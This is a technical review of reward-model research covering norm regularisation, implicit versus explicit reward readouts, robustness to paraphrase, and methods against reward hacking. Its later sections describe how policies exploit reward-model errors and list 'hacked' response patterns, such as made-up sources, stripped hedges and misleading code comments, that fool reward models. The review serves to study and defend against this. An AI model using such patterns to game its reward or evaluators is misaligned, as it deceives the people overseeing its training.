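The first test measures accuracy on pairs. The others use Kendall's τ to measure how well the reward model's ranking of four responses agrees with ArmoRM's. τ is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a τ of 0.6 means agreement on 80% of pairs. The backbones were base models that Hong and colleagues had first fine-tuned on chat data, and λ was 0.001.

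| Backbone | Loss | Both seen (accuracy, %) | New prompts (τ) | New sources (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Bradley-Terry | 81.3 | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | With BSR | 81.3 | 0.620 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Bradley-Terry | 84.2 | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | With BSR | 84.2 | 0.685 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Bradley-Terry | 84.8 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
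| Llama-3.2-3B | With BSR | 84.9 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Bradley-Terry | 85.0 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With BSR | 85.4 | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

BSR hardly changes accuracy on familiar text and improves every result on unfamiliar text, as one would expect if it reduces overfitting. But the gains are small. The largest, 0.024 on the last test, equals about 1.2 points of pairwise agreement, and there is almost no gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hong and colleagues trained with four random seeds but don't report the variation in these results, so it's hard to say which of the smaller gains are real.

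On new prompts, the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B model agrees with ArmoRM on 85% of pairs when the original 17 models wrote the responses and on 79% when the four new models did. BSR recovers only about one of those six points. Some of the drop may not come from overfitting, because the new models' responses may be harder to tell apart. The four new models are all fairly small and instruction-tuned, while the original 17 range from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, so their responses differ widely in quality.

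### Reinforcement learning and the 8-billion-parameter results

Hong and colleagues' most direct evidence about over-optimisation in the usual sense comes from using the Qwen2.5-3B reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They trained it with RLOO, which compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The policy's ArmoRM score kept rising under the BSR reward model but stagnated in the second half of training under the ordinary one.

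The main results come from a Llama-3.1-8B reward model trained on 80,000 Skywork comparisons. Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks, meaning the hard pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses separately from their correctness. In a hard pair, the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and in an easy pair the right one does. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 52.1% or 55.7%, depending on the setting. Accuracy on easy pairs fell and the overall score stayed flat, so the model seems to have put less weight on style without getting better at judging correctness.

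The paper also reports a 7% higher win rate and 40% shorter responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare a policy's responses with those of a strong reference model. The 7% is a relative increase, from 8.41% to 9.02%. That is a difference of about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts and could easily be chance. The responses are 40% shorter than those of the policy before reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the shortening is due to BSR.

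Two other differences make the reinforcement-learning comparison at this size hard to interpret. Skywork had already released the ordinary reward model, so its training may have differed in more than the BSR penalty. The two models' scores were also on different scales. During training, the policy's average reward moved within a range of about 6 points under Skywork's model and about 2 under the BSR model, but the KL penalty was equally strong in both cases. The KL penalty therefore probably restrained the BSR policy more, and a policy that changes less has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

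### Whether norm dispersion is the main source

Hong and colleagues never directly manipulate the norms of the hidden states. BSR and the other losses they test all act on scores, whereas Yang and colleagues' method, GRM, constrains the hidden states through text prediction. The norms varied less under BSR, but this could be a side effect of whatever improved the rankings.

The measured norms also look too similar to explain much. In the plots, they range from about 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5-3B and from about 90.75 to 92.75 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the largest norm exceeds the smallest by about 7% and 2% respectively. Differences this small can reverse the ranking of two responses only if their rewards are nearly tied. In the example, response B's norm had to grow by more than 25% for B to overtake A.

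The range is so narrow because Llama and Qwen backbones scale every vector to the same size just before multiplying its entries by the learned constants. Training can still change the vector's length somewhat, but it mostly has to change the direction. If the head has length 1, a hidden state of length 180 with a score of 10 is almost perpendicular to it, and removing the component that produces the score would shorten the hidden state by only 0.3. The growing distance between chosen and rejected responses must therefore come mainly from changes in direction.

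The results for two of the alternative losses also fit the theory poorly. A hinge loss stops rewarding a larger gap once the gap reaches a set margin, which removes the incentive that supposedly causes the problem. On the test with new prompts and sources, it raised τ by 0.007 for Llama-3.2-1B, lowered it by 0.019 for Qwen2.5-3B and made almost no difference for the other two backbones. The other loss divides each gap by √(r⁺² + r⁻²), so scaling up both scores does not lower the loss. It did worse than the ordinary loss on every test with every backbone. Hong and colleagues infer that the norms carry useful information and should be restrained only mildly. That may be right, but it weakens the claim that the spread of the norms is the main cause of the problem.

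A third loss, which pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down separately, did worse than Bradley-Terry everywhere. Hong and colleagues had predicted this because the extra push should increase the spread of hidden-state sizes. The result supports their explanation, but this loss also lowered accuracy on familiar text by 0.5 to 1 point, so it may just be a worse way to learn preferences.

A more direct test, which would take little compute, would be to divide every score from a finished reward model by |h| and check whether the model then ranks unfamiliar pairs better.

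### Follow-up work on distances between responses

The nearest published test is in *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025). They trained Gemma-2B-it on 80,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. On RewardBench, the ordinary model scored 72.25%, the BSR model scored 72.23%, and a model with an added layer that normalises each hidden state just before the head scored 72.25%. Gemma already normalises its final hidden states, so this layer may have had little left to correct. The BSR result neither confirms nor refutes Hong and colleagues' result, because it is a single comparison on a small backbone and they saw larger gains with larger backbones.

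Xie and colleagues agree that growing distances between hidden states can be harmful, but they propose a different mechanism. The size of the head's gradient on one pair is

σ(−gap) · |h⁺ − h⁻|,

so if the model is equally wrong about two pairs whose distances are 2 and 10, the second pair changes the head five times as much. Under a smoothness assumption, a similar relation limits the backbone's gradient. A correct program and a copy with one wrong variable have very similar hidden states, so the model learns little from such a pair even when it ranks the pair wrongly. In RewardBench, the reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

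The paper's method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. If the average is 6, the two pairs above get weights of 3 and 0.6 and contribute equally. The RewardBench average rose to 73.57%, and reasoning rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. In a smaller experiment with five seeds, the average gain was 1.5 points, with a reported error of 0.6. These results support the idea that the geometry of hidden states affects what a reward model learns. But NormBT changes how much the model learns from each pair and does not limit norms or scores.

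Another follow-up, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), accepts that runaway confidence is the problem and changes the loss so that its minimum lies at a finite score gap. It presents this as a theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation, but the proof only rules out predicted probabilities that approach 1. A reward model with moderate score gaps can still rank unfamiliar responses wrongly, and a policy can exploit those errors.

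## Reading the reward from a linear head or from token probabilities

GRM, ANCHOR and BSR change how the backbone trains, but still compute the score with a head on the hidden state. A language model can also work as a reward model without a head, because the probabilities it gives to the words of a response already define a score. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss, which makes their experiment one of the most direct tests of how much the readout alone matters.

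### Two scores from one language model

An explicit reward model computes u · h(x,y), as in the earlier sections. An implicit reward model keeps the language model's output layer and computes

r(x,y) = β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π(y) and π₀(y) are again the probabilities of response y under the model in training and the starting model, and β is a fixed positive number. For example, if training raises a response's log-probability from −100 to −90 and β is 0.1, the reward is 1. This is the reward inside the DPO loss, so every language model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model.

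At each position, a token's probability is proportional to e^(row · hidden state), where row is the token's row in the output layer's matrix, U. The log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit score depends on a hidden state for every token. The hidden state after the last token, the only one an explicit model uses, has little effect on the implicit score because it is used only to predict the end marker.

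*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how developers split the sum over tokens into separate rewards for each token or step, which lets them score the steps of a solution when they have labels only for the final answer. It also notes that training fits the score of the whole response, but this use depends on the scores of unfinished responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same log-ratio to compare two different base models.

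### The first comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on that dataset and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

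With Gemma 2B, the explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed. Lin and colleagues also used each reward model to rank a DPO-trained policy's own responses for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

The models in these comparisons differed in more than the readout. The explicit models were trained for one pass through the data, while the implicit models were trained for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO averages 55.4% as an implicit reward model, while two recent explicit models of the same size average 68.0% and 70.0%. This comparison is even less controlled because the models' training data differ,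 so the readout may explain little of the gap.

### One training step on an explicit model

Razin and colleagues look for the cause by examining how a training step on one pair changes the score of another response. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed, as in reward models with a frozen backbone, so only u or U changes.

For an explicit model, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to u is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A step with learning rate η therefore replaces u by

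u + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻).

Taking the dot product with the hidden state h of a new response gives the change in its score:

ηg · h · (h⁺ − h⁻).

This is the formula from the start of the report, and it is exact because the score is linear in u. The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. A paraphrase that the backbone maps to nearly the same hidden state therefore gets nearly the same change in score.

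### One training step on an implicit model

The implicit model's formula has an extra factor. Raising the log-probability of a token moves that token's row of U towards the current hidden state and moves every row away from it in proportion to the token's probability. Adding this up over all tokens, the reward of a new response changes by

ηgβ² · [Σ ρ(a,b) hₐ · h_b over the chosen response − Σ ρ(a,b) hₐ · h_b over the rejected response],

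plus terms of order η², which are small. Here a runs over the tokens of the new response, b runs over the tokens of the training response, and hₐ and h_b are the hidden states from which the model predicts them. The coefficient is

ρ(a,b) = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − p_b(a) − pₐ(b) + Σ pₐ(t) p_b(t),

where pₐ and p_b are the model's next-token probabilities at the places where a and b occur, and the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.

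If a and b are the same token, ρ is positive and the formula works much like the explicit one. If they differ, the two negative terms can outweigh the last term. The negative terms are largest when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of words with similar meanings. Rewarding one word is therefore more likely to lower another's score the more easily the two can replace each other.

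As a small example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the training pair ranks "yes" above "no". The last column is the coefficient with "yes" minus the coefficient with "no", and this difference is proportional to the change in reward.

| Response | Probability before the step | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Net effect |
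|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The reward of "sure" falls by exactly as much as the reward of "never", although "sure" means the same as the chosen response. Training therefore doesn't change the difference between their rewards. In an explicit model, the reward of "sure" would rise relative to that of "never" if the hidden state of "sure" were closer to that of "yes" than to that of "no".

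### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the hidden states are fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of model can rank the whole training set correctly. They also assume that training is gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and that the implicit model's reference is its own starting point. The test responses are single tokens that never occur as responses in training.

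Both models then reach perfect accuracy on the training set, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test set stays at exactly 0.5. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt, a training step changes only those two tokens' rows of U. Any two unseen tokens therefore keep their initial score gap of zero, and a tie counts as half correct.

The explicit model's accuracy depends on the max-margin separator, u*, which is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a score gap of at least 1. Earlier work on logistic regression showed that gradient descent turns u towards the direction of u*. After enough training, the explicit model therefore ranks test pairs the same way u* does. In the two-feature example, u* is (½,½), which ranks the test pair wrongly. The theorem guarantees good generalisation only if the backbone's features are already arranged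 so that u* ranks test pairs correctly.

Fixed hidden states are a harsher assumption for the implicit model than for the explicit one. With single-token responses, the implicit model scores a response using only the prompt's hidden state and the token's row of U, so the backbone never processes the response at all. If the backbone could also learn, training on "yes" over "no" would shift the prompt's hidden state along row(yes) − row(no). That would raise "sure" above "never" if

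[row(sure) − row(never)] · [row(yes) − row(no)]

is positive, which is likely because pretrained models tend to give similar words similar rows. The result of exactly 0.5 therefore belongs to the simplified setting, and how much of the problem remains in ordinary training is a question for experiments. Razin and colleagues trained every weight in theirs.

### Agreeing in other words

The first experiment used statements from a public dataset of personality questions, with 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing. The chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". After training, Razin and colleagues replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The table gives average accuracy for four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters,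 with three random seeds each.

| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

The explicit models succeeded because of features that the language models already had. When Razin and colleagues computed u* from the hidden states before any training, it ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models.

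The theorem doesn't predict an accuracy as low as 0.02, which is much worse than guessing. The wording of the responses may explain it. Both paraphrases that express agreement begin with "My", and so do two of the four rejected responses in the training data. Training lowers the probability of "My" at the start of a response, which lowers the scores of the two paraphrases that should be preferred. The experiment is good evidence that implicit models' scores depend on particular tokens. But it used only two paraphrases on each side, so the near-total reversal may be an accident of their wording, and other paraphrases could have given an accuracy closer to 0.5.

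### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and separate ones on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds fitted the training data about equally well. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases checked by hand, 39 kept the meaning.

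The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the six models and three seeds. The last column is for models that answer "Yes" or "No", discussed below.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
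| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

After training on chat, the explicit models are more accurate on every version of the chat test. In 18 comparisons between models with the same starting point and seed, the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 on both the original and the paraphrased responses, in 13 on the French ones and in 16 on the Spanish ones. The pattern was the same for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with other learning rates and values of β.

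However, the implicit models lose about as much accuracy as the explicit models when the text is paraphrased (6.7 points against 6.5), and much less when it is translated into French (3.0 against 10.7). They do worse on reworded text mainly because they already did worse on the original text. Razin and colleagues respond that the ordinary test set is itself a change of wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in kind but use different words. That fits their theory, and it would explain why both kinds of model get over 99% of the training pairs right but differ by 10 points on new ones. But the results would look much the same if implicit models learned less about quality from 2,000 pairs for any other reason.

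The strongest result for the token explanation is in mathematics. Among models trained on RewardMATH, the explicit models lead by 47 points on RewardBench's mathematics problems, which should be similar to the training data in content but different in style. However, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every right solution in this test has its final answer in a box, while every wrong one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format. The explicit models' score of 98.8% may partly reflect this, and rerunning the test with the two formats swapped would show how much.

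Under domain shift, the implicit models do as well or better. After training on chat, they average 72.0% on the three mathematics and code tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. Most of this lead also comes from the flawed mathematics test, and without that test it falls from about 10 points to 4, all on code. The advantage on code is more credible because there is also a 13.6-point advantage on code after training on mathematics.

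Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that the wrong programs often differ from the right ones by only a few tokens. Xie and colleagues found that such programs have very similar hidden states, which gives a head on the last hidden state little to tell them apart by. A score summed over tokens includes the altered ones directly.

In the other transfers from mathematics, both kinds of model score below 50% on UltraFeedback and its paraphrased and translated versions, so neither learned anything useful about chat.

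### Whether implicit models fail because they must also generate

Before this work, the usual explanation for the gap was that implicit models are trained on a harder task. An explicit model only has to recognise good responses, while raising an implicit model's reward for a response also makes the model more likely to write it. If writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, learning to write could interfere with learning to check. Lin and colleagues cite a conjecture of this kind.

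Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank correct responses above wrong ones without learning to write correct ones. They take any reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct response then has a reward δ higher than every wrong one, but the chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If β and δ are both 0.01, a model that was right once in a million attempts is now right at most about three times in a million.

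The proof shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. The bound is also loose for large reward gaps. With the same β, a gap of 1 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which is too large to rule anything out. The argument therefore has to be tested by experiment.

The experiment uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Finding one can take a long search, but checking a proposed route only requires looking up its edges. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 graphs with 10 vertices each, starting from Pythia-1B, a small language model. For each graph, the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle and the rejected response was an ordering of the vertices that did not form one.

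| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 200 new graphs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model checked cycles about as well as the explicit one, scoring 0.013 higher, a difference of fewer than three graphs. But it wrote no correct cycles when asked for one answer to each training and test graph. An implicit model therefore doesn't have to learn to generate before it can verify. The result also fits the token explanation, since the test responses use the same ten vertex labels as the training responses. It doesn't prove that the double role is harmless with ordinary text, where there are many more ways to write a good response.

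Two other differences between the readouts could matter. The implicit score uses hidden states from the middle of the response, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by giving an explicit model the average of all the response's hidden states and training an implicit model without the reference model. Neither change closed the gap or altered the general pattern.

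### Models that answer "Yes" or "No"

A third readout shows that token probabilities can give a reward without this problem. The model receives the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the probability that its next token is "Yes". Training raises the probability of "Yes" after chosen responses and of "No" after rejected ones.

These models behave much like explicit ones. They got every paraphrase right in the agreement experiment. After training on chat, they beat the implicit models on the original, paraphrased and translated responses but, like the explicit models, are weak on mathematics and code.

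The reason is that they always use the probability of the same token, at a point where the backbone has already processed the whole response. If "Yes" and "No" are the only tokens with appreciable probability, the reward is

σ([row(Yes) − row(No)] · h),

which is a linear head followed by a function that preserves rankings. Razin and colleagues' analysis of a training step agrees with this. The coefficient that links a new response to a chosen one is never negative, so similarity to a chosen response can't count against it. What seems to matter is whether the score comes from a hidden state that summarises the whole response or from the probabilities of the response's own words.

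The comparison is slightly less controlled than the main one because the Yes/No models use a different loss. They also start with a meaningful direction, while a new reward head usually starts with random weights. This may be why they did a little better than the explicit models on the translated responses, although the lead is only 1.0 to 1.5 points on tests of 200 pairs.

### When lessons spread too far

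A reward model that generalises what it learns to new text will also generalise bad lessons. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of medical advice in which the harmful response was labelled as better. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight areas, seven of which were new, including law, careers and home safety. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the harmful response.

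| Backbone | Language model before training | Language model after DPO | Explicit reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5 | 30.0 | 91.5 |

Before this training, the explicit Llama model preferred the harmful response in none of the pairs. The reversal therefore spread much further in the explicit models, as one would expect if they learn from hidden states that encode harm similarly across topics.

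The difference can't all be due to the readout, because the explicit models had already trained as reward models on 26 million comparisons and the language models had not. Puri and Prakash also scored the language models by average log-probability per token, without subtracting the reference model's, so these scores are not the implicit rewards that DPO trains.

The two kinds of training also changed the backbone in opposite ways. In the explicit Llama model, the angle between the final hidden states of sound and harmful responses shrank from 27.6° to about 3.5°. In the DPO-trained Llama model, it grew from 19.0° to at least 51°. The angle also shrank in a control model that learned only to prefer politer medical advice, but that model still preferred the sound response in about 90% of pairs, so the shrinking did not cause the reversal. The explicit head hardly changed during training even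 though all its weights were trainable, so nearly all the learning took place in the backbone, as it probably did in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

### Small rewordings that mislead explicit models

A reward model with a linear head depends less on wording than one that uses token probabilities, but it still isn't robust. Wu and colleagues altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested seven leading explicit reward models and three generative ones. The table shows how accuracy (%) changed for five of the explicit models. In the last column, the comment "bad" follows every line of the correct program and "good" follows every line of the faulty one.

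| Reward model | Paraphrase | Swapped answer formats in mathematics | Misleading comments in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Llama 3B | 90 to 76 | 93 to 80 | 96 to 10 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 91 to 75 | 95 to 73 | 93 to 22 |
| URM, Llama 8B | 85 to 73 | 98 to 91 | 86 to 15 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 88 to 80 | 94 to 95 | 96 to 56 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 83 to 68 | 91 to 71 | 80 to 39 |

Paraphrasing alone lowers accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Some of this drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since a language model wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only small samples. Changed meaning can't explain the drops in the other two columns, where the answers and the programs' behaviour stay the same. Neither larger models nor generative ones are consistently more robust, and a 70-billion-parameter generative judge fell from 92% to 82% on paraphrases. GRM's text-prediction loss doesn't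 prevent the problem, although it may reduce it.

The formula for the score shows why a linear head can't guarantee robustness. If a response y has the paraphrase y′, their scores differ by

u · [h(x,y) − h(x,y′)].

The difference in reward is zero only if the hidden states are the same or differ in a direction perpendicular to u. Hidden states also encode style and format, and the head learns to use these features if they differ between chosen and rejected responses.

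Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. If rewording a pair shrinks its score gap from 2 to 0.5, the ranking is still correct, but the probability the model gives the better response falls from 88% to 62%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares this probability before and after each change and tests whether it falls systematically.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the difference between the two scores directly. They trained a reward model on human ratings of responses and added the term

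α[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]²,

with α = 10 and paraphrases written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardBench's original pairs and on the altered ones, averaged over all the alterations.

| Category | Original, standard training | Original, with penalty | Altered, standard training | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
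| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty improves accuracy on altered text by 3 to 4 points in three of the four categories, but it lowers accuracy on the original text in all four. In the fourth category, safety, it also lowers accuracy on altered text, perhaps because the training data contained no safety examples. Adding the paraphrases as extra training data without the penalty helped less with altered text in the other three categories, so the benefit comes from tying the scores together and not only from having more text.

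Most of the benefit was on alterations other than paraphrasing, such as typing errors and irrelevant instructions, which the model had not seen in training. The benefit also extended to best-of-64 sampling and to fine-tuning on the selected responses. In every setting, a language-model judge chose the penalised reward model's results more often than the standard model's, with a win rate of up to 59%.

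## Changing the head: depth, structure and editing after training

Wu and colleagues' penalty requires training the whole reward model again. Other researchers have changed the head instead, in some cases without any training.

### Linear and nonlinear heads

GRM, which keeps training the backbone to predict text, normally has a nonlinear head. One layer turns the hidden state into 1,024 numbers, a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a second layer combines the rest into the score. On Mistral-7B this head has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear head. Yang and colleagues tested both heads with the SFT text loss. The table gives RewardBench accuracy (%).

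| Backbone | Training pairs | Average, linear | Average, nonlinear | Reasoning, linear | Reasoning, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 40,000 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 400,000 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40,000 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 400,000 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 71.2 |

The linear head had the better average in three of the four rows, entirely because of its reasoning scores. The nonlinear head led on the harder chat questions in every row, by 0.7 to 2 points. The text loss also had only a tenth as much weight in the linear models, so the head is not the only difference. When the text loss was instead DPO without a reference model, the linear head was never more than 0.3 points ahead and was once 4.9 points behind. Adding another layer to the nonlinear head slightly raised Gemma's scores on MT-Bench and RewardBench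 but lowered its score on HHH-Alignment. These results are weak evidence that simpler heads transfer better.

There is still a good reason to expect it. A linear head gives a feature the same weight everywhere, while a nonlinear head can change the weight from one region to another, including regions without training data. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, quality, which runs from 0 to 2 in the training responses. A nonlinear head might compute

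quality − 2 · max(0, quality − 2).

The second term is zero on all the training data, so training leaves its weight at its random starting value. A new response of quality 3 then scores 1, while a response of quality 2 scores 2. A linear head trained on the same data would rank them correctly.

A deeper head's flexibility can also be useful, because it lets the head learn how features combine. A linear head can learn that refusing is good for harmful prompts and bad for harmless ones only if the backbone already encodes that combination. But a backbone trained along with the head can learn such combinations itself, so a deeper head adds less.

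### Scoring through sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict what the head can do with the hidden state. Their model, BNRM, computes

r = θ · Φ,

where θ lists the strengths of many factors in one response and Φ lists the factors' weights, which are the same for all responses. No entry in either list can be negative, so a factor can add to the reward but can't subtract from it.

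The hidden state sets a probability distribution for each entry of θ, and training draws θ at random from these distributions. Training maximises

E[ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)] − η · (KL for θ + KL for Φ),

where the KL terms measure how far the distributions are from priors that favour values near zero. The intention is that each response activates only a few factors, and that Φ switches off the unreliable ones. However, nothing in this objective identifies length as a bias. If longer responses usually won in the training data, a length factor could earn a large weight.

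The table gives accuracy (%) with Gemma-2B-it. The backbone trains as well, so these results don't isolate the head.

| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| 40,000 | BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| 40,000 | GRM with BNRM | 74.1 | 82.4 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
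| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| 400,000 | BNRM | 77.0 | 86.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM with BNRM | 76.6 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 71.3 |

BNRM improves every out-of-distribution score, but it does more than prevent overfitting, because in-distribution accuracy also rises by about 5 points. Adding GRM's text loss brings no consistent benefit. Duan and colleagues probably copied the scores for the ordinary model and GRM from Yang and colleagues, since the numbers match, so differences in training could explain part of the gain. BNRM's advantage over GRM is also smaller on a newer backbone. With Gemma 2 2B and 400,000 pairs, both score 88.2% on HHH-Alignment, and BNRM leads by 0.7 points on MT-Bench.

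Sparsity may not be the main reason BNRM beats ordinary training, because Duan and colleagues report that it does so even at extreme values of η, which controls how strongly the priors act. The random sampling or the extra layers that produce θ could matter more.

The evidence that BNRM removes bias is mixed. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong response, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still worse than guessing. On the easy pairs, where style favours the right response, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap between easy and hard pairs therefore grew by about 4 points, when it should have shrunk if the model relied less on style. Nearly all of the 3-point gain in the overall score came from safety questions.

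### Editing a finished head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change the head of a finished reward model without any training. Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one that looks as good but has a specific flaw. The flaws fall into 13 patterns. Eight concern legal and compliance questions. These include made-up sources, missing parts of a legal test, and hedge stripping, which removes words such as "likely" from a conclusion. The other five come from an existing benchmark and include answering a slightly different question. For the legal pairs, GPT-5-mini wrote hacked responses of nearly the same length as the good ones, and law students supervised by attorneys reviewed them.

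Eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Accuracy varied widely between patterns. The 3-billion-parameter GRM got every pair right when the hacked response reversed the burden of proof, but only 21.4% of pairs right when the hacked response removed the hedges.

For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal patterns with the lowest accuracy on a training set of 18 to 20 pairs per pattern. It then takes these steps:

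1. Keep the "fooled" pairs, in which the hacked response scores higher.
2. Average h(hacked) − h(good) over those pairs and scale the result to length 1, which gives one direction per pattern.
3. Build the matrix P that projects any vector onto the subspace spanned by these directions.
4. Replace the head u by u − αPu.

At α = 1, the new head is perpendicular to every hacking direction. The good and hacked responses in the fooled training pairs then have the same average score, but the head can still misrank many of those pairs. When α is above 1, the head penalises what it used to reward. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so HARVE reverses the preference in all eight models. At 2.50, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward.

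Each hacking direction is based on an average of only nine fooled pairs, and sometimes on just three. The directions overlap with general style, which Liu and colleagues measured by comparing long and short good responses. But removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average, so the hacking directions must contain something more specific than style.

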